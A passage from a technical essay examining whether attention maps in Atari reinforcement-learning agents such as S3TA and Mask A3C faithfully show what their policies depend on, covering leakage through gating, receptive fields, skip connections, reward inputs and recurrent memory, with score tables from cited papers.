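The test provides little information about diffuse heads, because it barely changes them. If all 540 weights are equal, none is below the cut-off of a tenth of the maximum. The cut-off also removes nothing if the brightest cell has a weight of 0.01 and the other 539 share the remaining 0.99 equally. Each of those has a weight of about 0.0018, which is above the cut-off of 0.001 even though the brightest cell's weight is more than five times larger. Some heads were diffuse in both of the games that Mott and colleagues plotted, so part of what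 the agents received from the wider screen probably survived the test.

The cut-off also comes only after the agent has scored all 540 cells, so the content of the dark cells can still affect which cells pass it.

The test is also limited because it measured scores rather than actions. A score sums up thousands of decisions, so an agent could choose differently in many frames and still finish with a similar total. A reaction that matters only in rare situations might not show up in 15 runs. Finally, the test covered only four of the 57 games, and the paper discusses the maps of all four as examples.

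### Gates that multiply features in place

Some agents with attention maps multiply the features of each cell by a number, called a gate, and pass the whole grid to the next layer instead of computing a weighted sum. The map looks much like S3TA's, but a low gate restricts the policy less than a low attention weight does.

To see why, compare what one unit of the next layer receives in each design. Number the cells $k$, and let $W$ be the unit's learned weights:

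$$\text{weighted sum:}\;\; \sum_c W_c \sum_k A_k V_{k,c} \qquad\qquad \text{gates:}\;\; \sum_k \sum_c W_{k,c}\, g_k V_{k,c}$$

When attention combines the cells into a weighted sum, a unit in the next layer has one weight per channel, so it can amplify a channel but not a particular cell. When attention instead multiplies each cell by a gate and keeps the cells separate, the unit has a weight for every channel of every cell. If a cell's gate is always 0.01, training can make that cell's weights 100 times larger, and the cell then contributes exactly what it would have with a gate of 1 and the original weights. Fixed weights can't exactly cancel a gate that varies from frame to frame, but they can still give a cell with a small gate a large effect on the unit.

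*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) uses gates of this kind. It adds a small module to DQN's convolutional network, just before the fully connected layers. The module computes one gate per cell with the SoftPlus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is always positive and has no upper limit. The gates don't have to add up to one. The "free lunch" in the title means that the agent provides a map without lowering its score.

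They trained five agents per design on each of six Atari games and evaluated every agent 8,192 times. Their main design, Sparse, keeps DQN's convolutional layers. Its cells cover large, overlapping parts of the frame, so its maps are coarse. A second design, Dense, uses cells that cover small areas, so its maps are much sharper. Dense fits in a reasonable amount of memory only if the network sums the gated features over the grid. The table gives mean scores for both designs and two altered versions of Sparse.

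| Game | No attention | Sparse | Sparse, gates normalized | Sparse, features summed | Dense, features summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 6,584 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 598 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 4,524 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 3,409 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,161 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 11,206 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

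Sparse scored about as well as the network without attention, or better, though the scores vary a lot. In Space Invaders, the standard deviation of its scores was 13,230, more than their mean. Dividing the gates by their sum lowered the mean score in five of six games, clearly in Ms. Pacman and Seaquest. Summing the features over the grid lowered it in all six. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that summing the features destroys information about position, such as where the ball and paddle are in Breakout. They note that S3TA adds a spatial basis to deal with this, but they didn't try it.

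Normalization and summing are also the two steps that limit what a dark cell can contribute in S3TA. Sparse omits both and scores better as a result, but this makes its map weaker evidence about what the policy received. Dense has a sharp map but scored below Sparse in every game. Much of that gap probably comes from the sum, because Dense beat the summed version of Sparse in four games.

Another experiment fits the idea that later layers can compensate for the gates. If all the module's parameters are zero, every gate equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the module shrinks all features by about 30%. Nikulin and colleagues tried a version of SoftPlus that gives 1 instead, but the scores didn't change significantly. This shows only that the overall scale is unimportant, not that the trained agents amplified particular dark cells.

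The paper also compares the maps with recordings of where human players looked. No design was best across the games. On one measure, where zero is chance level, Dense reached 1.385 in Breakout but −0.230 in Space Invaders. An agent's map could closely match human gaze while its actions depended on something else. The paper's evidence that a Sparse agent in Seaquest "completely ignores targets in the top part of the screen" is that the map doesn't respond to them, but the features of those targets still reach the fully connected layers.

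Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, combine elements of both approaches. Their Atari agent computes its attention weights with a softmax, so they add up to one. It then multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight and passes the resulting grid to further convolutional layers, without summing over locations. Pham and Cangelosi expect the weights outside important locations to be negligible. But the features from low-weight locations stay separate from those from high-weight ones, so later layers can scale them up again.

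### Mask A3C and its inverted masks

In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) also gate features in place. Their agent, Mask A3C, has separate masks for its policy and value branches. A small convolution followed by a sigmoid computes each mask, which multiplies the features in each cell by a number between 0 and 1. The masked features go straight to a fully connected output layer, which has separate weights for each cell. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the mask never blocks a cell completely.

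Itaya and colleagues tested what happens when the mask changes, which Nikulin and colleagues did not. They replaced the policy mask $M$ with $1 - M$, which makes bright cells dark and dark cells bright, and played 100 episodes of each of six games. The mean score fell from 640.0 to 1.8 in Breakout, from 5,314.1 to 194.4 in Ms. Pacman and from 19,212.5 to 420.2 in Space Invaders. The new score is about the level of random play in Breakout and slightly below it in Ms. Pacman. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the mask highlights regions that are useful for getting a high score.

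That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't support premise 1. Inverting the mask weakens the bright cells and also strengthens the dark ones. A cell with a gate of 0.05 now has one of 0.95, so its features are 19 times stronger than in training. The agent may have failed because it lost the bright regions, because the dark ones overwhelmed the output layer, or both. A test of premise 1 would set the low gates to zero and leave the high ones unchanged, as the cut-off test did for S3TA.

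*Mask-Attention A3C* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the agent, which adds a training penalty that teaches it not to attend to regions that don't affect its decisions. This should remove meaningless bright spots. Premise 1 rules out the opposite error, a dark region that does affect the decision.

The 2021 experiments include a possible example of that error. In Seaquest, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when the submarine needed to surface for air. Itaya and colleagues pasted a full gauge into the image before the submarine had refilled. The policy mask stopped highlighting the gauge at once, and two displayed frames later the submarine turned back down. They take this as evidence that the gauge strongly influences the agent's behaviour. If so, the full gauge helped send the submarine down while the policy mask was dark over it. They show only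 one such sequence, so the submarine might have turned for another reason. Still, the pattern matches the imaginary ball game, where an empty corner affected the action without attracting any attention.

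## Information that enters before or beside the attention module

The cut-off test on S3TA examined which cells an answer comes from, but not what those cells contain. If the vision network has already copied information from a dark region into a bright cell, the attention map shows the weights correctly but is misleading about which parts of the screen the answer depends on. This is a problem for premise 2, that a cell describes only its own part of the current image. Information can also reach the policy through connections that bypass the attention module, which is a problem for premise 3, that the policy has no other source of information about the image. Some of these connections operate within a single time step, without using the policy's memory.

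### The receptive field of an S3TA cell

A cell's receptive field is the part of the input, present or past, that can affect it. For a stack of convolutions, it depends on each layer's kernel size $k$ (the width of the filter) and stride $s$ (how far the filter moves between positions). If the cells of one layer have receptive fields $r$ pixels wide and lie $j$ pixels apart, the next layer has

$$r' = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j' = s\,j$$

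The layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list in their appendix give the following values for S3TA:

| Stage | Kernel | Stride | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second convolution | 4 | 2 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 | 8 |
| ConvLSTM, current frame | 3 | 1 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 | 8 |
| ConvLSTM, frame from $n$ steps ago | 3 | 1 | 36 + 16$n$ | 8 |

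(If the network has a third convolution, as the main text states, the receptive field is at least this large.)

The last row grows because the ConvLSTM is recurrent. At each step, a cell takes in the current features of the 3 by 3 block of cells around it and those cells' outputs from the previous step. Those outputs depended on their own neighbours, so information can travel one cell further with each step. A cell can depend on a region 52 pixels wide in the previous frame and 196 pixels wide in the frame from ten steps ago.

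The grid has 27 rows, so information from the bottom row takes about 25 steps to reach a cell in the top row. S3TA repeats each action for four game frames and skips the frames in between, so 25 steps are 100 frames, or about 1.7 seconds at Atari's 60 frames per second. After that, any cell can hold information from anywhere on the screen. A cell in the middle of the grid can do so in about half that time.

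This calculation shows what the architecture allows. It doesn't show that a trained S3TA agent stores distant content in its cells.

A cell's receptive field is a square 36 pixels wide, about 4% of the screen, so the cell's features can't depend on anything in the current frame outside that square. This limit doesn't apply to older frames, and in many games an old frame is nearly as informative as a new one. The wall in Breakout loses one brick at a time, so a record of the wall from two seconds ago is almost up to date. If the cell with the ball also held a summary of that wall, the policy could use the summary while the attention map showed attention only on the ball.

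The bottleneck may encourage cells to gather content from their surroundings before the attention module reads them. A head that spreads its attention over many cells mixes their values together. If one cell already holds content from its surroundings, the head can focus on that cell and still return a broad description. Training could find this solution, because Mott and colleagues train on sequences of 50 steps, twice as long as content needs to cross the grid. But this argument is only a reason to look for the effect.

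### How far content spreads in practice

A feature's receptive field includes every pixel that can influence it, however weakly. The effective receptive field describes how strong each pixel's influence is. Researchers measure this by taking the gradient of the feature with respect to each pixel and adding up the gradients over many images, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) explains. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the influence follows a bell curve around the centre and covers only a fraction of the full receptive field.

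Distance also matters more as layers accumulate. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives that, with a stride of 1 and filters that treat all directions alike, a signal diffuses and its width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The theoretical receptive field grows in direct proportion to the number of layers, so the signal spreads over a shrinking fraction of it.

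S3TA's ConvLSTM applies a 3 by 3 filter with a stride of 1 at every step, so it resembles such a stack of layers. If each step averaged a cell with its two neighbours in the same row, then after 25 steps most of a cell's content would still be within about 8 cells (two standard deviations) of where it started, and a cell 25 places away would receive about one part in 850 billion. Under this assumption, the screen-wide receptive field would hardly matter.

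Trained filters don't have to average, though. A filter with all its weight on the left neighbour moves content one cell to the right at every step with little loss, and filters like that would help a network that has to follow moving objects. The square-root law is therefore a reasonable default assumption for S3TA, but it may not hold.

Mott and colleagues' saliency maps can't settle whether the attention bottleneck restricts what the agent's decision depends on. The researchers blurred only the last frame, after more than 200 undisturbed ones. The ConvLSTM's memory of the earlier frames was the same in every case, so the maps omit any influence from content that entered a cell earlier. Their agreement with the attention map is evidence only about the last frame.

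*Object Context Leaves a Halo* (Kumar and Jain, 2026) suggests a better test. It studies vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let the patches exchange information through attention. Kumar and Jain encoded the same patches from 900 photographs twice, once within the full photograph and once within a crop that left their pixels unchanged. They computed the cosine distance between each patch's two feature vectors, which is zero if the vectors point the same way. In the smallest model, halfway through the network, the average distance was 0.31 for background patches next to an object and 0.23 for those far from any object. Part of this distance comes from the position code, which the crop also changes. In untrained networks of the same design, the average distance was 0.01 to 0.02, so training can greatly increase the effect of connections that hardly matter at first.

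The equivalent experiment for S3TA would change distant parts of earlier frames, keep the pixels near an attended cell the same in every frame, and measure how much that cell's value vector changes. Mott and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

### A cell drawn as a local spot

To draw an attention map, researchers enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the frame, so each S3TA cell covers a block about 8 pixels wide. The cell's receptive field in the current frame extends 14 pixels beyond that block on every side and has about 20 times the block's area. The map therefore shows the cell's position in the grid but not how much of the screen can affect it.

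Pham and Cangelosi call a version of this the "spatial problem" of attention-based agents. They give a formula for the horizontal distance between a pixel and the place where the enlarged map shows it, for a single convolution:

$$D_x = mS\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l_x\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

$L$ is the width of the filter's window, $S$ the stride, $W$ the width of the frame, $m$ the column of the cell and $l_x$ the pixel's position within the window. If the stride equals the window width, neighbouring windows don't overlap and both terms are zero. S3TA's two convolutions combined have a window of 20 pixels and a stride of 8, so the displacement on a 160-pixel frame can reach 11 pixels.

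(The formula assumes that the network adds no padding at the edges of the frame. S3TA must use padding, because its grid would otherwise have 24 by 18 cells. With padding, the convolutions can displace a pixel by up to about 6 pixels beyond the edge of the drawn block.)

They also describe a "one-to-many problem". An object in the overlap between windows contributes to several cells, so the network can get information about it from any of them. In S3TA, a pixel that isn't near the edges lies in the receptive fields of 16 to 25 cells.

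Pham and Cangelosi looked for both problems in the published S3TA videos. In Space Invaders, they found that attention on the enemies was shifted to the top left in one head and to the bottom left in another. In Riverraid, one head's attention lay to the left of a fuel tank, while another's appeared as several spots around it. The one-to-many problem can explain why two heads shift in different directions, because each head may read the same object from a different neighbouring cell. A fixed error in the drawing would shift all four heads the same way, since they share one grid.

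Alternatively, the heads may not serve to locate the object at all. Mott and colleagues interpret attention on empty space in front of a ball or beside a ship as a trip wire. Pham and Cangelosi interpret attention next to an object as a displaced view of that object. For spots within about 14 pixels of an object, we can't tell from the map alone which interpretation is right, and neither paper tests this.

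### Keeping cells local

Pham and Cangelosi address this by using only non-overlapping convolutions before the attention module, so each cell it receives depends only on its own block of pixels. Overlapping convolutions follow the attention module. The agent's input is a stack of four frames, so a cell still describes its block over a short period, and the maps show trails behind moving objects.

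They trained four versions of an agent called Rainbow on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each and report these human-normalized scores:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 922.4% | 139.8% |
| Attention after overlapping convolutions | 955.5% | 146.0% |
| Attention after non-overlapping convolutions, no further convolutions | 896.2% | 133.5% |
| Attention after non-overlapping convolutions, overlapping ones afterwards | 944.4% | 157.2% |

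(The paper labels the two columns the other way round. This is probably a slip, since a few enormous scores normally push the Atari mean far above the median.)

Using local cells seems to reduce performance only slightly if later layers can combine them. The full design also had a higher mean score than S3TA on six games (1,969.8% against 1,796.6%), although that is a small selection.

The design was meant to produce accurate maps, but the scores don't measure their accuracy. Pham and Cangelosi judge it by looking at the videos, and they describe the masks as accurate in all 57 games. They could also have checked it numerically, as Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021) did in *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning* by comparing the peaks of their agent's mask with the true positions of objects in three Atari games. In Ms. Pacman, the peaks detected 72% of the objects, and 52% of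 the peaks were on an object. Such a check would still measure only whether attention lands on objects. The better argument for Pham and Cangelosi's design is that the architecture guarantees that a cell's features come from the block drawn on the map.

AttentionAgent offers the same guarantee more simply, because it computes each patch's key and query from that patch's pixels alone. The rest of the screen affects them only through slight blending when the agent shrinks the frame. AttentionAgent therefore satisfies premise 2, but this makes little difference because its controller receives only coordinates.

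Image classifiers and robots also commonly mix information before selecting from it. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) argues that many classifiers apply their masks to deep features "already contaminated by background cues due to large receptive fields".

Vision-language-action policies, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction, often discard most of their image tokens (the vectors that represent image patches) to save time. According to *ActPrune* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), earlier methods choose which tokens to discard only after the vision encoder has processed the whole image. By then the kept tokens may have absorbed content from the discarded ones, so the kept patches don't show everything the policy could use. *ActPrune* drops some patches before the encoder, but averages them into a few coarse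 tokens that the policy still receives. Its experiments measured speed and success rates, but not how much discarded content survives in the remaining tokens. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) restricts the encoder further by blocking attention to the masked patches in every layer.

### Previous rewards and actions

Two of the inputs to S3TA's policy, the previous action and the previous reward, never pass through the attention module. Mott and colleagues omit both from their diagram of the agent "for clarity" and from the equation for the policy LSTM, so a reader going by the diagram and equation alone would think the answers and queries were the only inputs.

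The previous action mostly records what the policy has just done. The reward is more of a problem for premise 3, since it can depend on an event anywhere on the screen. In Breakout, a reward means that the ball has just hit a brick and is probably heading back down. The policy receives this information even if none of its heads attended to the ball or the wall.

The reward input carries little information. Mott and colleagues clip rewards to between −1 and 1 for training. If they clip this input too, it has only three possible values in a game that awards whole points, so it can carry at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits per step. The timing of a reward may still be very useful, and a recurrent policy can add up rewards over a whole game.

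Whether this counts as leakage depends on what one holds fixed. The reward comes from the game, not the pixels, so painting over a dark region would leave it unchanged. For interventions on the image, the reward is strictly a separate sensor. However, a lack of attention on an exploding enemy doesn't show that the policy had no information about the explosion, because the reward can carry that information.

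The reward input also complicates one of Mott and colleagues' examples. They pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest in an unexpected place. The agent attended to the fish, fired at it and turned away. The shot couldn't destroy the fish, which existed only in the image, so the agent turned back and fired again. They explain the second attack as the agent observing that the fish was still there. That is plausible, but the shot had also failed to produce the usual reward, and the policy received that information directly. Repeating the experiment with the missing reward supplied by hand could separate the two explanations.

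AttentionAgent has no such inputs. Its designers report that the controller has 2,483 parameters, which is exactly the number in an LSTM with 20 inputs, 16 units and 3 outputs (if it has two sets of biases, as in common software). Adding a reward or a previous action as an input would increase that number. AttentionAgent therefore satisfies premise 3 within a single time step.

### Gates that never close

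In some agents, the unattended features themselves go around the attention module. The simplest way to build this is residual gating. Let $x$ be the features of a cell and $M$ the mask's value there, between 0 and 1. An ordinary gate passes on $xM$, as in the Mask A3C agent of Itaya and colleagues and in the agent of Wu and colleagues. A residual gate passes on

$$x(1+M) = x + xM$$

Where $M$ is zero, the ordinary gate blocks the cell and the residual gate passes $x$ unchanged. Where $M = 1$, the residual gate doubles $x$, so every cell's features are multiplied by at least half as much as the brightest cell's. In the earlier example of a focused S3TA head, each dark cell had only about 1/4,850 of the bright cell's weight. Yet a drawing of $M$ would show the unattended cells as black in both cases.

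Liu, Zhang and Ballard (2018), in *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this form. They multiply the features by a mask with values between 1 and 2 so that "no information is discarded". The idea came from psychology experiments suggesting that people register some of what they don't attend to. Batch normalization then rescales the features, and the whole grid goes on to the later layers.

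An experiment by Liu and colleagues with a simple game shows that a higher score is weak evidence of what an agent ignores. A one-pixel ball falls down a 20 by 20 screen, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. In the harder version, a lattice of background dots is almost as bright as the ball. The agent caught the ball more than 90% of the time with both attention and normalization, but only about half the time with one of them or neither. Attention left the background at its original strength. The attention mask helped because the researchers had made it by hand from the true positions of the ball and paddle, so the agent could use it to find them.

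For their Atari agents, they computed the mask from the motion between two frames and found moderate improvements in four games. Here too, the policy would have full access to a motionless object with a mask value of zero.

### Skip paths in self-attention agents

Self-attention modules usually include a residual connection, which adds each cell's original features to the attention output. This connection makes deep networks easier to train, but it also lets every cell's features reach later layers without passing through the attention weights.

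Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this type at DeepMind. Each cell $i$ of a convolutional grid becomes an "entity" with a feature vector $e_i$, and each entity attends to all the others. With one attention head, the module computes

$$\tilde e_i = \text{LayerNorm}\Big(e_i + \text{MLP}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j\Big)\Big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the attention that entity $i$ pays to entity $j$, $v_j$ is the value of entity $j$, MLP is a small network and LayerNorm rescales the result. The agent then takes the maximum of each channel over all entities and passes these maxima to the policy.

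Suppose almost no attention goes to entity 7, so $w_{i7}$ is practically zero for every $i$. The features $e_7$ still enter $\tilde e_7$ through the first term. If $\tilde e_7$ has the highest value in some channel, it alone determines what the policy receives in that channel. An object that receives almost no attention can therefore determine the action.

The attention weights in this agent show which entities draw on which others. In Box-World, a puzzle in which the agent collects coloured keys to open boxes, Zambaldi and colleagues found an attention head in which each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. This is good evidence that the agent had learned the relation between keys and locks, but they don't present the weights as a complete record of what the policy used. The agent solved more than 98% of levels, while versions without attention solved fewer than 75%.

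Stacking attention modules also brings back the problem of mixed features. The first module adds information from the whole room to every entity's features, so when the second module attends to a lock, the lock's features may also describe other objects. Agents needed more than one module for the harder levels of Box-World.

In the StarCraft II agent, information also enters both before and after the attention module. A ConvLSTM with a 3 by 3 kernel comes before the attention, and its grid has only 8 by 8 cells, so content in one cell can reach any other at most six steps later. Information about the player and the last action is added after the attention. The agent also rules out actions that the game doesn't currently allow, so the state of the game limits the decision directly.

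Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, tested what happens without the skip path. They added self-attention in one or two places between the convolutional layers of an Atari agent. The next layer receives the attention's output plus the original features in the standard versions, but only the attention's output in the "pure" versions. The table shows the highest average score each version reached in training, over three runs.

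| Game | One module, with skip | One module, pure | Two modules, with skip | Two modules, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 4,217 | 3,119 | 2,638 | 2,252 |
| Tutankham | 211 | 212 | 212 | 205 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 31.9 |
| Atlantis | 3,272,823 | 3,120,225 | 3,093,157 | 2,583,775 |
| Krull | 9,136 | 9,171 | 8,912 | 6,668 |
| Demon Attack | 315,727 | 307,539 | 329,837 | 5,510 |
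| Bowling | 55.2 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 26.3 |
| Frostbite | 1,481 | 1,036 | 3,554 | 3,173 |
| Asterix | 13,556 | 6,461 | 13,253 | 3,106 |
| Breakout | 353 | 376 | 345 | 148 |

With one module, removing the skip path lowered the score in seven of the ten games, often only slightly. With two modules, it lowered the score in nine, including a 98% drop in Demon Attack. Each version had only three runs, but the losses with two modules are too large and consistent to be mostly chance.

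The agents may have relied on features that bypassed the attention module, but the results could also arise because networks without skip paths are harder to train. Cutting the skip path in an agent already trained with one would better show what that agent used, although the sudden change might by itself disrupt the later layers.

Manchin and colleagues describe their method as producing "a faithful visualisation of the policy". They compute the maps in their paper from the gradient of the chosen action's score with respect to the last convolutional layer, rather than from the self-attention weights. That layer receives the combined signal from the attention and the skip path. This is the more sensible choice for an agent with a skip path, because a map of the attention weights would leave out any information that bypassed the attention.

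## Memory and the queries it generates

Premise 3 requires that the policy gets its information about the image only from the attention module. An agent could satisfy this within every time step and still violate it across time steps, because a policy with memory also acts on what it received from earlier frames. In S3TA, memory also produces the queries, so it influences what the attention module returns for the current frame.

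### How S3TA forms a query

Let $s(t)$ be the state of the policy LSTM after step $t$, $q(t)$ the four queries and $a(t)$ the four answers. Without the previous action and reward, one step of the loop described by Mott and colleagues is

$$q(t) = Q_\psi\big(s(t-1)\big), \qquad s(t) = \text{LSTM}\big(a(t),\, q(t),\, s(t-1)\big)$$

The LSTM combines the answers, the queries and its old state into a new state and an output, and the output determines the action. The old state was computed the same way at step $t-1$, and so on back to the start of the episode. The query at step $t$ can therefore depend on every earlier answer, as well as on earlier actions and rewards.

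Memory affects the action in three ways. The LSTM has its previous state, the queries determine which parts of the frame the answers describe, and the queries are also an input to the policy. The third adds no information, because the LSTM already has the state that the queries came from, but it probably makes the answers easier to use. For example, the meaning of an answer that describes an enemy depends on whether the query could match anywhere on the screen or only the spot beside the ship.

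### An action whose cause is no longer on the map

Suppose S3TA is playing Seaquest and attends to the oxygen gauge at step 100, when the gauge is nearly empty. For the next five steps it attends to nearby enemies, and at step 106 it heads for the surface. The attention map for step 106 highlights the enemies and the submarine but not the gauge. Someone who saw only this map would probably conclude that the agent was fleeing.

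At frame 106, the agent is acting on what it read from the gauge in frame 100, so changing the gauge in frame 100 would alter the action, but changing it in frame 106 might not. A test that disturbs only the current frame, like the saliency maps in the S3TA paper, would therefore also miss the cause.

Sorokin and colleagues published a sequence much like this one from their soft-attention agent. On the first screen, the agent attends mostly to the oxygen gauge and partly to the nearest enemies. As the submarine rises, the attention moves to the submarine, and the later maps don't show why it is rising. The sequence doesn't prove that memory kept it rising, since the agent may have learned to continue upwards whenever it is close to the surface. Brief attention to the gauge is apparently not unusual. In *Action Q-Transformer* (2023), another agent attended to it only in frames where the oxygen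 was running out.

Recurrent agents rely on memory more in some games than in others. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, replaced the continuous memory of trained Atari agents with a small set of discrete states, which they could inspect. Some policies reacted to the screen and made no meaningful use of memory, while others made no meaningful use of the screen.

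*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tried a cruder test, shrinking the LSTM's memory vector by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The paper calls this result preliminary, because the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Attended now and attended at some time

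"The decision depends only on attended regions" can mean two things once an agent has memory. Let $u_t$ be the content that the agent attends to at step $t$. The present claim and the cumulative claim are

$$\text{action}_t = f(u_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{action}_t = F(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_t)$$

The oxygen example refutes the present claim. The agent could attend to the same content at step 106 in two games, yet surface in one and stay down in the other because the gauge readings at step 100 were different.

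It doesn't refute the cumulative claim, because the agent did attend to the gauge. More generally, memory can only keep what it has received. If the other premises hold at every step and information enters memory only through the attention module, the first state depends only on $u_1$, the second only on $u_1$ and $u_2$, and so on. The queries add no other dependence, since the agent computes them from the same states.

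AttentionAgent's decisions also depend on more than the patches it selects from the current frame. Its ranking of patches has no memory, but its controller is an LSTM. Ten patch positions from a single frame don't show which way a fireball is moving, so the controller presumably compares them with earlier positions. For Tang and Ha's statement that the agent decides "solely on these patches" to be true, "these patches" would at least have to include those from earlier frames.

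Even the cumulative claim isn't exactly true for S3TA, because the other premises fail to some degree and information also enters through the reward input and the vision core's own memory. Memory makes such failures last longer. If small attention weights let through a rough count of the bricks in Breakout even once, the LSTM can keep that count for many steps.

### What the current frame can and cannot influence

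S3TA computes its queries before it processes the current frame, so the frame can't affect them. The four queries contain 4 × 72 = 288 numbers, and the policy receives all of them. If they depended on the current frame, they could carry a summary of the whole screen to the policy without passing through the attention weights, and no attention map would show it.

The frame still influences the weights, because every cell supplies a key and the softmax compares them all. Suppose a query gives the ball's cell a score of 8 and the other 539 cells a score of 0. The ball's weight is

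$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 539} \approx 0.85$$

If the background changes so that each of the other cells scores 1, the ball's weight falls to about 0.67, even though the query and the ball are the same. In a channel that responds only to the ball, the answer shrinks by about a fifth. A map in 256 shades of grey, scaled to its brightest cell, would show one white cell on a black background in both cases.

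Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) raise this problem about S3TA specifically in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They note that the agent computes its attention weights from the raw observation and its memory, and that the explanation leaves out this computation. This makes it hard to tell whether the highlighted content is what matters or whether the pattern of attention carries information from elsewhere on the screen.

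The label "top-down" doesn't help with this question. Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, doubt that it marks a real difference, since training shapes the queries and the image features together and for the same goal. Their criticism of the label is fair, but the architecture still prevents the agent's query at step $t$ from containing anything about frame $t$, however the agent was trained.

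### The seven-game ablation

Mott and colleagues tested whether queries from memory improve play. They trained two altered agents on seven games for two billion steps each. One learns its queries during training and keeps them fixed during play. The other has no queries and weights each cell by the length of its key vector. Both keep the rest of S3TA, including the policy LSTM. The table gives human-normalized scores.

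| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |
| Median, as reported | 541.1% | 274.7% | 274.5% |
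| Mean | 975.5% | 615.2% | 561.0% |

The median score doubles when queries come from memory, but this is partly an accident, because the median game for both altered agents is Enduro, where all three designs tie. The paper reports significant drops in six of the seven games, but the final scores show clear drops in only five.

The result is reversed on Seaquest, where the agent scored 28.2% with queries from memory and 1,435.9% with fixed queries. Mott and colleagues attribute this to enemies appearing in a very specific pattern, so that the game needs little sequential decision-making. But the key-length agent doesn't have queries from memory either, and it scored only 49.4%. Luck may be a better explanation, because the same S3TA design scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the paper's main results, about 19 times its score in the ablation.

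S3TA's advantage is probably real in the five games with a clear drop, because its score in the main results also beats both altered agents in each of them. Without that second comparison, such a large difference between two agents of the same design might cast doubt on these games as well.

The ablation shows that memory helps direct attention. It is weaker evidence about what a particular action depends on, because all three agents have a policy LSTM and can act on earlier frames. An agent with fixed queries could still read the oxygen gauge and surface several steps later.

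### Task state or a clock

In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer objected to this experiment. The reviewer noted that queries from memory differ from fixed queries in two ways: they can reflect the state of the task, such as low oxygen, and they can vary over time. The ablation removes both, so it can't show which one raises the score. The reviewer proposed adding a baseline that learns a separate attention mask for each time step, regardless of what has happened in the game. In a note published with the reviews, the area chair asked for some of the suggested experiments.

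The altered agents' ConvLSTM could still count steps and change the keys accordingly, so even a fixed query can produce attention that varies over time. This weakens the objection, but a count that the agent has to learn inside a convolutional layer may be much harder to use than one supplied as an input.

A recent experiment outside Atari shows that the concern is realistic. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find a red ball in a small grid world while seeing only the area in front of them. An LSTM agent beat a memory-free agent by 25 percentage points. A larger memory-free agent that also received the time step came within 3.3 points of the LSTM, but enlarging the agent without giving it the time step had no measurable benefit. Most of the LSTM's apparent advantage therefore came from knowing the time, which was useful because episodes ended after 32 steps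 and the reward shrank over time.

Timing could be even more useful in Atari. Danesh and colleagues converted recurrent policies for seven deterministic games into finite-state machines and looked for decision points, which are states where the next step depends on the screen. They removed the branches at each decision point one by one, as long as the machine maintained its score. In every game they could remove all the branches, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. One Seaquest machine went from 46 decision points to none and still scored 2,580.

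The original policies did respond to the screen, but often for no useful reason. In Pong, one policy chose between three routines based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position, and one routine alone did just as well. Danesh and colleagues warn that attention maps can mislead people in such cases, because a bright spot on the ball looks like evidence that the policy is tracking it.

These policies had no attention bottleneck, and the method didn't produce clear machines for stochastic games. S3TA's Seaquest agent also reacted to the fish pasted into its frames, so it wasn't just replaying a sequence of actions. Still, we can't assume that an Atari agent moved because of whatever it was attending to.

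The reviewer's distinction also affects how much a current attention map leaves out. If S3TA's memory mostly tracks time, the map omits little of the earlier screen content that influenced the action, though it can't show the time being tracked. If the memory tracks events such as low oxygen, the map omits their causes.

### Attention in place of memory

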